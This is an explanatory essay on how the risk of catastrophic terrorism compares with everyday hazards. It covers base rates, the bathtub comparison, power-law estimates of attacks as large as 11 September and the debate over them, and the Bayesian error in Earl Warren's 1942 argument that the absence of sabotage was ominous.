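# Rare Catastrophic Terrorist Attacks and Everyday Risks: Base Rates and Trade-offs in Threat Assessment

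## How does terrorism compare with everyday risks?

Terrorism is violence, or the threat of it, by people outside government who pursue a political, religious or social goal by frightening many more people than they attack. In most Western countries it kills few people in an ordinary year, far fewer than road crashes, falls or household accidents. But on 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States in one morning. A catastrophic attack is one that kills thousands of people or more, and 11 September is the benchmark.

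Threat assessment means estimating how likely catastrophic terrorist attacks are and how much harm they would do. Intelligence agencies, insurers and academics all attempt it, and their answers differ widely. Some argue that public fear of terrorism is out of proportion to the deaths it causes, and that the money spent on counterterrorism would save more lives elsewhere. Critics start from the same death counts but reply that past deaths are a poor guide to the danger, because the worst attacks are rare and deliberate.

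### Four basic quantities

A base rate is how often an event happens in a given population over a given period, before considering any evidence about the particular case. For example, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). In a population of about 340 million, that is a base rate of roughly 1 death per 9,300 people a year.

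Expected loss is the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over all outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills 3,000 people, and a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies. The expected loss is 0.01 × 3,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 30 deaths a year. A hazard that killed exactly 30 people every year would have the same expected loss, even though the attack would not happen in about nine decades out of ten.

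Governments compare lives with money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they count as the benefit of preventing one death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current American figure, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year. It was $9.1 million in 2012.

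The break-even probability is the chance of an attack at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. At $14.2 million a life, an attack that killed 3,000 people would cost $42.6 billion in deaths alone. A measure that cost $426 million a year and was certain to stop that attack would break even if the attack had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. If the measure worked only half the time, the chance would have to be 2 per cent.

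### The bathtub comparison

*Terrorism and Bathtubs*, a 2018 article by the political scientist Mueller and the civil engineer Stewart, gives the fullest comparison of terrorism with household accidents. They compared deaths from terrorism, as recorded in the Global Terrorism Database, an academic catalogue of attacks since 1970, with deaths from other hazards. They put an American's annual risk of death at 1 in 9,500 from traffic, 1 in 725,000 from drowning in a bathtub and 1 in 4 million from terrorism between 1970 and 2016. By these figures, an American was about 400 times as likely to die on the road in a given year as in a terrorist attack, and five or six times as likely to drown in a bathtub. Some of their figures follow, from the highest risk to the lowest.

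| Hazard | Place and period | Deaths a year | Annual risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | US, 2014 | 136,000 | 1 in 2,350 |
| Traffic accidents | US, 2014 | 33,736 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Homicide | US, 2014 | 15,809 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Terrorism | Northern Ireland, 1970–2015 | 38 | 1 in 52,000 |
| Terrorism | US, 2001 | 2,982 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | US, 2011 | 431 | 1 in 725,000 |
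| Tornadoes | US, 2008–2017 | 100 | 1 in 3.1 million |
| Terrorism | US, 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4 million |
| Terrorism | Great Britain, 1970–2016 | 9 | 1 in 6.2 million |
| Lightning | US, 2006–2015 | 31 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Mass public shootings (non-terrorist) | US, 1999–2013 | 29 | 1 in 10 million |
| Terrorism | US, 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39 million |

These figures are historical, but newer ones still show more deaths on the roads than from terrorism. For 2025, the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) lists 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide, including 57 in Western countries, 28 of them in the United States. The US figure is an annual risk of about 1 in 12 million, and about 1,300 people died on US roads for each person killed by terrorists. The Western total was 280 per cent higher than in 2024, but 2024 had very few deaths. Terrorists killed 990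 people in the West between 2007 and 2025, or about 52 a year, so 2025 was close to average. The peak was 194 deaths, in 2016.

Mueller and Stewart (2010), in *Hardly Existential*, compared the risk of terrorism with the limits that regulators in several countries apply to other dangers. Regulators tend to treat an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million or 1 in 2 million as acceptable. The risk from terrorism in the United States is well within the acceptable range. To raise it to 1 in 100,000, terrorists would have to carry out an attack on the scale of 11 September at least once a year. However, regulators set those limits for hazards such as nuclear plants and carcinogens, where nobody is trying to cause harm, so the limits may not apply unchanged to terrorism.

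The comparison has irritated many people who work on security. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, endorsed three objections from the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox. One is that terrorism is an assault on civil order, which a fiftyfold increase in attacks would threaten but a fiftyfold increase in bathroom deaths would not. Another is that baths are useful, and people accept risks that bring them a benefit. Mueller and Stewart reply that lightning and disease bring no benefit either, yet a disease that kills six people a year attracts very little research money. They also accept that death counts are only a first approximation, and that a proper assessment must include economic damage and fear.

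Fox's remaining objection, which is statistical, is the most damaging. Household accidents are numerous, small and unrelated, so their total changes little from year to year, while the total for terrorism depends on a few very large events. Anderson quotes the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff: "People who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong."

### How the period changes the rate

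The American figures partly support Fischhoff. Between 2014 and 2025, US road deaths were lowest in 2014 and highest in 2021, when they were about a third higher, so almost any recent year works as a base rate for driving. For terrorism, the choice of years changes the result by a factor of nearly 400. The annual risk was 1 in 101,000 in 2001 alone, 1 in 4 million over 1970–2016, and 1 in 39 million over 2002–2016.

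The middle figure depends heavily on a single year. Terrorists killed 3,463 people in the United States over those 47 years, 2,982 of them (86 per cent) in 2001. Without 2001, 481 deaths remain, about ten a year, and the risk drops to about 1 in 28 million. Single attacks can also account for a large share of deaths in other years. Of the 117 people killed in the quiet period between 2002 and 2016, 49 died in one night at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. In 2025, a single truck attack in New Orleans caused half of the American deaths.

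Mueller and Stewart reply that tornado deaths also vary by up to twenty-fold from one year to the next, and nobody concludes that tornadoes can't be analysed. Their point about method is reasonable, but terrorism deaths vary far more. The toll in 2001 was nearly 300 times the average for the other years in the series.

All three rates are correct. The lowest describes an ordinary year. Estimating the long-run average requires a period in which attacks like 11 September appear as often as they tend to occur, and nobody knows how often that is. The series starts in 1970 only because the database does. If such an attack happens once in 47 years, it adds about 63 deaths a year to the American average; if it happens once in 200 years, it adds about 15. Explaining why large attacks make averages this unstable requires looking at the whole distribution of attack sizes.

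Whether bathtubs are deadlier than terrorism depends on the period chosen. On the long average they were, but in 2001 terrorism killed about seven times as many Americans as drown in bathtubs in a year. Roads were deadlier than terrorism in every period of the past half-century. Even in 2001, the risk from terrorism was less than a tenth of the risk from traffic, and it would take about twelve attacks as deadly as those of 2001 in one year to match the road deaths of 2025.

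### How place and definition change it

A national average can hide large differences within a country. For 1970–2007, Mueller and Stewart put the annual risk at 1 in 43,000 in Northern Ireland, during and after its sectarian conflict, and 1 in 5.2 million in the rest of the United Kingdom. A high rate also does not imply large attacks. Most of the victims in Northern Ireland were assassinated with firearms, and only five attacks there killed more than ten people. The United States, by contrast, has had a low rate in most years and one enormous attack.

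It is also not always clear which country's count a death belongs in. The British count includes the 1988 airliner explosion over Lockerbie, Scotland, although most of the 270 dead were American. Almost all the deaths in Canada's count occurred on one Air India flight from Montreal, which a bomb destroyed over the Atlantic in 1985. No significant attack had occurred in Australia by 2007, but bombers in Bali had killed 92 Australians. The Australian risk was 1 in 7.1 million when those deaths were counted. That figure predates the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, which killed 15 people.

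The risk can be much higher outside the West. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that 98 per cent of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred in countries with an armed conflict. In Burkina Faso, where jihadist groups are fighting the government, terrorists killed 846 people out of a population of about 24 million, a risk of around 1 in 28,000. In a small country, a single attack can make the risk this high. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 killed over 1,100 people in Israel, which put a resident's risk of death for that year at roughly 1 in 9,000, about the same as an American's risk of dying on the roads. The claim that terrorism is rarer than bathtub drownings applies to particular countries, mostly rich and at peace.

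In conflicts, it is often unclear which killings count as terrorism. Of the dead in Burkina Faso, 643 were soldiers or police and 157 were civilians. The deadliest attack anywhere in 2025 killed 120 soldiers at a military position there. If only the civilians are counted, the risk in Burkina Faso falls to about 1 in 150,000. Until 2003, the US State Department counted only attacks that involved more than one country and struck noncombatants, which included soldiers only if they were unarmed or off duty. Under that rule, the worldwide toll averaged 482 deaths a year. The department then widened its definition to include much of the violence within countries, including a good deal of the war in Iraq, so its later totals are not comparable with the earlier ones. Mueller and Stewart prefer the old rule because, they argue, people in rich countries fear sporadic attacks at home, not civil war.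 That choice is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes most of the world's terrorism deaths.

Peaceful countries have a milder form of the problem. In their later article, the same two writers counted an attack as terrorism only if it had a political, economic, religious or social goal and aimed to send a message beyond its immediate victims. They listed mass public shootings without such a goal separately, at 29 American deaths a year, compared with 8 a year for terrorism after 2001. Reclassifying shootings that caused 8 of those 29 deaths as terrorism would double the terrorism figure.

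Terrorism has become harder to distinguish from other violence. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, 40 per cent of attacks in the West in 2025 had no identifiable group or ideology behind them. *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026), from the American extremism laboratory PERIL, attributes 228 deaths since 2014 to "nihilistic" violent extremists, who most commonly target schools and often have no political programme that a database could record. Whether those deaths count as terrorism depends on the definition used.

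Counts of road deaths also depend on definitions, but the differences matter less. NHTSA counts a death if it occurs within 30 days of a crash on a public road. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports the agency's estimate of 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 18,460. The gap of about 10 per cent would not change any comparison with terrorism.

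It is hard to estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack from these counts, for three reasons. First, the averages depend on very few large events, and in the United States on one. Second, a shortage of attackers, good defences and luck would all produce the same low toll, so the cause of a quiet period is unclear. Third, there are no cases to count of attacks larger than any on record, so officials and writers describe imagined ones, and those descriptions come to be used in place of data.

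## What can past attacks tell us about the chance of a much larger one?

No terrorist attack has been deadlier than 11 September, but there have been thousands of smaller ones. If attacks become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises, the number that killed 10, 50 or 200 people may indicate how often to expect one that kills 3,000. Hydrologists and insurers estimate how often the worst floods will occur in much the same way. Whether this works for terrorism depends on the shape of the pattern and on whether it holds for attacks deadlier than any recorded.

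### Heavy tails

The severity of terrorist attacks follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but common enough to dominate totals and averages. Human heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) imagines an America with about the same average height as now, but with heights distributed the way terrorist attacks are. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. But 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, and the average would describe almost nobody.

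The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the power law. For attacks that kill at least ten people, it has this form:

chance that such an attack kills x people or more = (x/10)^(1 − α)

The tail exponent, α (alpha), describes how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier. Attacks that kill ten times as many people are 100 times rarer if α is 3, but only ten times rarer if α is 2. The best-known estimate for terrorism is 2.4, which makes attacks ten times as deadly about 25 times rarer. It comes from *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset and his colleague Ryan Woodard.

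The formula matches most of the record. Their database, RAND-MIPT, lists 994 attacks between 1968 and 2007 that killed ten people or more. With α = 2.4, about 104 of those should have killed at least 50, and about 40 should have killed at least 100. Leaving out 11 September, Reich and Porter (2013) count 102 and 33 in their published *Discussion* of the paper. The fit is less clear for the largest attacks. The formula predicts about four that killed 500 or more, and the database has two at most. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, but much of the later dispute is about whether attacks of that size really are rarer than the formula predicts.

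The exponent α also determines whether the mean number of deaths per attack is finite. At α = 2, attacks ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, so attacks that kill 100 to 1,000 people cause as many deaths in the long run as attacks that kill 10 to 100, and the same is true of every further tenfold step. The mean is therefore infinite at α = 2, and it is also infinite at any lower value. At α = 2.4, each tenfold step contributes only about 40 per cent as many deaths as the step below it, and the mean is 35 deaths per attack in the tail.

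The variance, which measures how widely the sizes scatter, is infinite when α is 3 or less. (This is the standard boundary, though Clauset and Woodard mention infinite variance only for α below 2.) At 2.4, the average is finite but the variance is not, so a single new attack can greatly change any estimate of the average, and the usual margins of error do not apply.

For international attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found an α of 1.93, which implies no finite mean. The number of people an attack can kill is limited, so in practice the average depends on that limit. If the limit were 3,000 deaths, the average would be about 10 deaths per deadly attack. If it were 3 million, the average would be about 24, and the whole difference would come from attacks larger than any on record.

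### Are accidents statistically different?

Deaths from household accidents have no such tail. In 2017 the Royal Statistical Society's international statistic of the year was that lawnmowers kill an average of 69 Americans a year, compared with two killed by immigrant jihadist terrorists. *Are lawnmowers a greater risk than terrorists?* (Fenton and Neil, 2018) sets out the objection of Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes on risk and extreme events. Lawnmower deaths have separate causes. If they are independent and average 69 a year, the chance of 138 or more in one year is below one in a billion. Terrorism deaths share causes, because one cell can kill many people in an attack and can attack more than once, so a single attack could kill a thousand New Yorkers. The figure of two deaths a year also came from a period that left out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

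Justin Fox, who drew on Taleb in objecting to the bathtub comparison, compared terrorism with house prices in his Bloomberg View column. American house prices had not fallen nationally for more than 50 years before 2006, and then they collapsed. Fox argued that even 50 years of terrorism data might not be enough to predict the next year with confidence.

In *Terrorists vs. Chairs*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander made a related complaint about comparisons that start counting on the day after the last major attack. He drew a parallel with Haiti, where an earthquake on 12 January 2010 killed, by his figure, about 100,000 people. Starting the count on 13 January can make furniture look more dangerous to Haitians than earthquakes.

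Alexander then extended the argument to kinds of attack that have never happened. A nuclear attack that killed 3 million people once a century would add 30,000 deaths a year to the average. That figure depends on the assumed frequency, and one such attack every 10,000 years would add 300 deaths a year. The example shows that the long-run average could be far higher than the recorded one, but it doesn't show that it is. Alexander also accepted that people probably overestimate the risk of terrorism even when the count includes 11 September.

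Mueller and Stewart had already pointed out that tornado deaths are uneven too. They reply that 11 September has so far been "an aberration, not a harbinger". Hardly any other attack, before or since, has done a tenth as much damage, even in war zones. They also accuse Taleb of selection bias for studying the unexpected events that turned out to matter and ignoring those that did not.

However, a wide gap between the largest event and the next is fairly normal in a heavy-tailed distribution. The 11 September attack on New York killed about 5.5 times as many people as the next deadliest attack in the RAND-MIPT database. Under a power law with α = 2.4, the largest attack will be at least 5.5 times as deadly as the second largest about 9 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of attacks. The gap is therefore unusual, but it is weak evidence that 11 September was a different kind of event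 from the other attacks. The charge of selection bias, which is fair against a collection of famous shocks, is weaker against a database that includes small attacks as well as large ones.

Fox and Taleb are right that accidents and terrorism have differently shaped distributions, but that alone does not rule out estimating the chance of very large attacks.

### Clauset and Woodard's estimate

Clauset and Woodard asked how likely it was, judging by all the other attacks, that at least one attack worldwide between 1968 and 2007 would be as large as 11 September. They used data on 13,274 deadly attacks.

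1. They removed the attack on New York, which the database lists separately from those on Washington and Pennsylvania, with 2,749 deaths. The deadliest attack left was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people in August 2007.
2. They looked for the death toll above which a power law fits best. For each candidate, they measured the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, and they kept the candidate with the smallest gap. It was ten deaths, and about 7.5 per cent of the attacks were at least that large.
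3. They made an artificial record of the same length by drawing attacks at random from the real one, returning each to the pool before drawing the next, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted the tail again and calculated the chance that at least one attack would reach 2,749 deaths.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times. The average of the results is their estimate, and the spread gives a 90 per cent interval. Statisticians call this kind of resampling a bootstrap.
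5. They did the same with two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal. Both can resemble a power law over a limited range but eventually fall away faster.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one attack, 1968–2007 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starts at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail estimated afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
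| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

A hand calculation gives nearly the same answer as the simpler power law. With α = 2.4, the chance that an attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people is (2749/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.0004. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 994 attacks gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32 per cent.

Clauset and Woodard had defined an outlier as an event with a probability below about 1 per cent. All four estimates are well above that, so they concluded that 11 September was not an outlier. Their tests could not establish which of the three curves was right, so they report the whole range, 11 to 35 per cent. Spread over 40 years, that is a worldwide chance of 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year.

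In the same model, the amount that the largest attacks add to expected loss depends on α. With α = 2.4, attacks at least as deadly as the one on New York account for about 11 per cent of all the deaths expected in the tail, or roughly 90 deaths a year worldwide at the attack rate of 1968–2007. With α = 2.2, their share is 32.5 per cent, or nearly 500 deaths a year. About 15 per cent of the resampled records produced a value close to 2.2. American roads alone killed more than 36,000 people in 2025. As long as α stays above 2, therefore, including the tail raises the long-run average for terrorism considerably but leaves it far below the toll from traffic. For international attacks, where α is 1.93, the comparison requires an assumption about the largest possible attack.

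Other ways of dividing the data gave very different estimates. Before 1998 the database covered mainly international attacks, and those alone gave a chance of 48 per cent over the 40 years, with an interval of 31 to 61 per cent. An analyst could in principle have made that estimate before 11 September, which helps to answer the suspicion that Clauset and Woodard fitted their model to a known result. But the estimate is inconsistent with the 35 per cent for all attacks, because a huge international attack cannot be more likely than a huge attack of any kind. Clauset and Woodard note that the two intervals overlap. The discrepancy gives a fair indication of how imprecise the method is.

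The Global Terrorism Database uses a broader definition and lists 38,255 deadly attacks between 1970 and 2007. Its data gave an estimate of 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85 per cent. For members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the estimate was 3 per cent with a computer-selected starting point for the tail and 23 per cent with the starting point fixed at ten deaths. Those countries had only about 5 per cent of the deadly attacks, so there was much less data to fit. The OECD estimates are the most relevant for the West, but they differ by a factor of about eight.

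### What other statisticians objected to

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the paper with six comments. In *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) highlighted two assumptions that the commenters questioned, one about how to model extreme events and the other that attacks are independent draws from a single unchanging distribution.

Reich and Porter tested the shape of the tail with a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. It includes the power law as a special case, but it can also bend downwards or stop at a maximum size. They put the chance of an attack like the one on New York at 9 per cent if the tail started at ten deaths, 1 per cent if it started at 50, and close to zero if it started at 100. They suspected that ten was too low. They argued that meteorologists would not use ordinary thunderstorms to predict the rainfall from tropical storms, and they doubted that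 853 attacks with more than ten deaths were comparable to 11 September.

Raising the threshold leaves little data. Apart from 11 September, only 33 attacks killed more than 100 people, and a curve with several adjustable parameters can take almost any shape when fitted to so few points. Excluding 11 September is the right way to test whether it was an outlier, but a near-zero estimate of the chance of another attack that size is hard to accept when one has already happened. Reich and Porter did not call the original analysis inappropriate, and they found that the power-law results changed much less when the threshold moved.

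Mohler (2013), in another comment, found a similar bend among bombings, the weapon type with the highest estimate. A single power law gave a 37 per cent chance that a bombing would match the death toll of 11 September. When he let the slope change at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4 per cent. He chose 80 by eye, only 43 bombings killed more people than that, and the evidence for the bend fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

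Mohler also asked whether the power law's predictions are physically possible. With α = 2.4, there is a 1 per cent chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills more than 37,000 people. With α = 2.2, that threshold rises to 130,000. If people with knives or guns cannot kill that many, then above some death toll the probability of deadlier attacks must fall faster than the power law predicts. Schoenberg (2013) proposed a tapered version of the power law, which seismologists use for some earthquake records, and thought that 11 September might be an outlier under this version after all.

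The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran the original code on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. A 90 per cent interval should contain that probability about 90 per cent of the time. The intervals came close to this in four of the six set-ups, but in the other two they contained it only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. When the data came from the generalised Pareto distribution and the threshold was chosen automatically, the method tended to overestimate how heavy the tail was.

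In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard gave two reasons for preferring the power law. It was the only tail model for which anyone had published a mechanism that would produce such a pattern in terrorism, and a simple curve is less likely than a flexible one to fit noise in the data. They admitted that researchers still disagreed about which mechanism was correct, if any, and that statisticians had no settled way to choose the threshold or to compare curves fitted to different numbers of attacks. Their point about overfitting is a good reason to distrust an estimate of zero from 33 attacks, but it doesn't show that the straight line continues past 500 deaths.

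Critics questioned the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Gill (2013) pointed out that terrorism had changed over 40 years. The groups that attacked Western Europe in the 1970s had mostly gone, and terrorism had become common in places that once had almost none. He added that the databases mostly cover attacks that took place and include little about those that the plotters cancelled or the authorities stopped. Clauset and Woodard had themselves acknowledged that, in calculating their probabilities, they had assumed prevention would work about as well as it did in the past.

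White (2013) used American presidents to show how badly past rates can mislead. In 1864 no president had been assassinated, so a forecast from past data would have been zero for the next 40 years, but three were killed by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who looked back over those years would have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, and there was only one after 1901. White also noted that the same risk can sound ominous or trivial depending on the period used to express it. For example, a chance of 11 to 35 per cent over 40 years is around 1 in 100,000 a day.

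Later research has mostly confirmed that the tail is heavy in places with many attacks. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) examined the 40 cities with the most conflict between 2002 and 2014 and found that deaths per attack followed a power law across cities of different sizes and climates. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) found similar heavy tails in the deadliest countries, including Iraq, Afghanistan, India, Pakistan and Colombia. The tail may be even heavier for wars. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) fits war casualties with a distribution that corresponds to an α of about 1.6, well within the range where the mean is not finite.

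These findings make it harder to argue that the pattern was a quirk of one database. They do less to settle the dispute about the very largest attacks, because most of the new data comes from insurgencies, where frequent attacks kill dozens of people. An attack that kills thousands in a country at peace might need different people, planning and weapons, in which case data from Baghdad would be of little help in estimating the danger in New York.

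### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also made a forecast that can now be checked. They put 11 September back into the data and estimated the chance of at least one attack of that size, anywhere in the world, between 2012 and 2021. The estimate depended on how many deadly attacks there would be in total. The database had recorded only 180 in 1999 but 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so they considered three scenarios for the number of attacks.

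| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (about the level of 1998–2002) | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 (about the level of 2007) | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 (pessimistic) | 64% | 82% | 94% |

Mohler noted that the number of attacks matters more here than the choice of curve. His model of how attack rates rise and fall predicted 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths over the decade, which is closest to the middle row.

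The decade was more violent than assumed in the middle row. *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), published by START, the University of Maryland centre that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, reports that attacks peaked at nearly 17,000 in 2014 and fell to 8,473 in 2019. START recorded more than 13,400 attacks in 2016. It counted 10,900 in 2017, 28 per cent more than in 2012, so 2012 had about 8,500.

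Those totals include attacks that killed nobody. Between 1970 and 2007, about 39 per cent of the attacks in the database were deadly. If that share still held, there were roughly 3,300 to 6,600 deadly attacks a year from 2012 to 2019. At 5,000 a year, the three models imply a chance of about 40 to 80 per cent that at least one attack in the decade would match 11 September. The conversion is rough because the forecast used a different database with a narrower definition.

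No attack did. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of captured Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014. It killed more than 1,000 people, though some would classify it as a war crime instead of terrorism. A truck bomb in Mogadishu killed more than 500 in 2017, and the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka killed more than 250 in 2019.

One decade without such an attack is only weak evidence about which model is better. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the log-normal gave an 81 per cent chance of a decade without one and the power law gave 54 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. At 5,000 a year, the ratio was nearly three. This favours a thinner tail, but not by enough to reject a heavy one. If the chance of an attack were 46 per cent in every decade, it would take five decades without one to reject the forecast at the usual 5 per cent level. At 19 per cent, it would take fourteen decades, and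 the test would assume that terrorism stayed the same for all 140 years.

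## What can be inferred when no attack happens?

On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, told a congressional committee in San Francisco that the state had seen no sabotage since the war began. Warren, who later became Chief Justice of the United States, called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", according to the hearing transcript, *National Defense Migration* (1942). Many people thought it meant that the enemy had planned no sabotage there, but Warren believed that a fifth column, a hidden group of enemy supporters, was waiting to strike at the same time as a Japanese attack on the coast. The committee's chairman, John Tolan, agreed that saboteurs would be "fools to tip their hands" before then.

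Warren was speaking in support of removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Two days earlier, President Franklin D. Roosevelt had signed Executive Order 9066, which allowed military commanders to exclude anybody from areas they designated. General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, had used the same argument when he asked for that power on 14 February, writing that the absence of sabotage was a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. The government then forced 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and into camps, nearly 70,000 of them American citizens, according to DocsTeach's *Personal Justice Denied Recommendations*. About 85,000 were still in custody in December 1944.

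In 1980 Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians. Its report, *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), found no documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth-column activity by any identifiable Japanese American or Japanese resident on the West Coast. The commission concluded that military necessity had not justified the removals, and it blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. It wrote that it would be hard to concoct "a more vicious, less professional piece of military ..." than DeWitt's inference. Warren wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the Virginia Quarterly Review, that he had "since deeply regretted" the order and his testimony for it.

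Warren's conclusion was false. But sound reasoning can also lead to a false conclusion, so the argument needs checking separately.

### How silence changes a probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, replied to the argument in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). He argued that if sabotage would make a hidden network more probable, the absence of sabotage must make it less probable. Yudkowsky took the quotation from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who wrongly wrote that Warren was governor at the time and that a questioner brought up the lack of sabotage. Warren brought it up himself.

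The reason is arithmetical. A prior is the probability that somebody gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It has to equal the average of the probabilities they could end up with, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(network) = P(sabotage) × P(network, given sabotage) + P(no sabotage) × P(network, given no sabotage)

The prior probability is a weighted average of the probabilities we would assign after seeing sabotage and after seeing none, so it lies between them. If sabotage would raise the probability above the prior, the absence of sabotage must lower it.

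Suppose the prior probability that a network exists is 50 per cent. If it exists, it has a 40 per cent chance of committing visible sabotage within eleven weeks. If it doesn't, there is still a 10 per cent chance that somebody acting alone will commit sabotage in that time. The overall chance of sabotage is therefore 25 per cent. If sabotage happens, the probability of a network rises to 80 per cent, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 40 per cent. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, equals the prior (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50).

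A likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The chance of eleven quiet weeks is 90 per cent without a network and 60 per cent with one, so the ratio is 1.5 in favour of no network. Multiplying even odds by 1.5 gives 3 to 2 against a network, or a 40 per cent chance that one exists.

The ratio can also be very close to 1. In Yudkowsky's example, fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that a creature never existed. If a network had only an 11 per cent chance of acting within eleven weeks, against 10 per cent for lone saboteurs, the absence of an attack in that time would favour "no network" by a ratio of just 1.01.

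Warren made a similar inference from the lack of informants. He had asked some 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty. None had, which he found "almost unbelievable", because Germans and Italians often volunteered such information. But if there was little disloyalty to report, he should have expected a lack of reports.

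### A network that waits

Readers who commented on *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* objected that two hypotheses were too few. A network might strike whenever it could, or it might wait on purpose, in which case there would be no attacks, just as if no network existed.

The table divides the earlier 50 per cent prior between a network that strikes when it can and one that waits. It also adds a second observer who, like Warren, is almost sure that some network exists. The first kind of network has a 40 per cent chance of staying quiet for eleven weeks. If the network is waiting, or if there is no network, the only risk of an attack in that time is the 10 per cent chance of a lone saboteur.

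| Hypothesis | Chance of eleven quiet weeks | Doubter, before | Doubter, after | Believer, before | Believer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 90% | 50% | 60% | 5% | 7% |
| Network that strikes when it can | 40% | 30% | 16% | 55% | 35% |
| Network that waits | 90% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 58% |

Eleven quiet weeks lower the probability that any network exists from 50 to 40 per cent for the doubter and from 95 to 93 per cent for the believer. For both, they also make a patient network more likely, because some of the probability that the impatient network loses goes to the patient one. Yudkowsky is therefore right that silence is evidence against a fifth column, but somebody with the believer's priors can, without contradiction, be more worried about a large, coordinated attack after those weeks than before.

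The transcript fits that reading fairly well. Warren was already certain that saboteurs existed because the Axis powers had, he claimed, used fifth columns against every country they fought, not because of the silence. The silence convinced him that the sabotage would be "timed just like Pearl Harbor was timed".

However, neither observer could use the absence of an attack to decide between a waiting network and no network. The chance of no attack was 90 per cent under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1 and each observer's prior odds between them did not change. The doubter still thought "no network" two and a half times as likely as a waiting network, and the believer still thought a waiting network eight times as likely as none.

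Warren had little evidence for his prior. In *Exclusion and Evacuation*, which the National Park Service publishes online, the commission noted that he admitted having no evidence of sabotage or espionage, and that California had investigated neither. Instead, he offered maps of Japanese-owned land near airfields and power lines. The commission concluded that his presentation had "no probative value" and that a map of Italian-owned land would probably have looked just as alarming. Members of Tolan's committee also believed that Japanese residents of Hawaii had helped the attackers at Pearl Harbor, largely because the navy secretary had said so in December and censorship kept other accounts from reaching the mainland.

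Some commenters suggested that officials might have had better, secret evidence from decoded Japanese messages. Such evidence could justify a higher prior probability that a sabotage network existed. But the lack of sabotage would still not have been evidence that a network was waiting to act rather than nonexistent.

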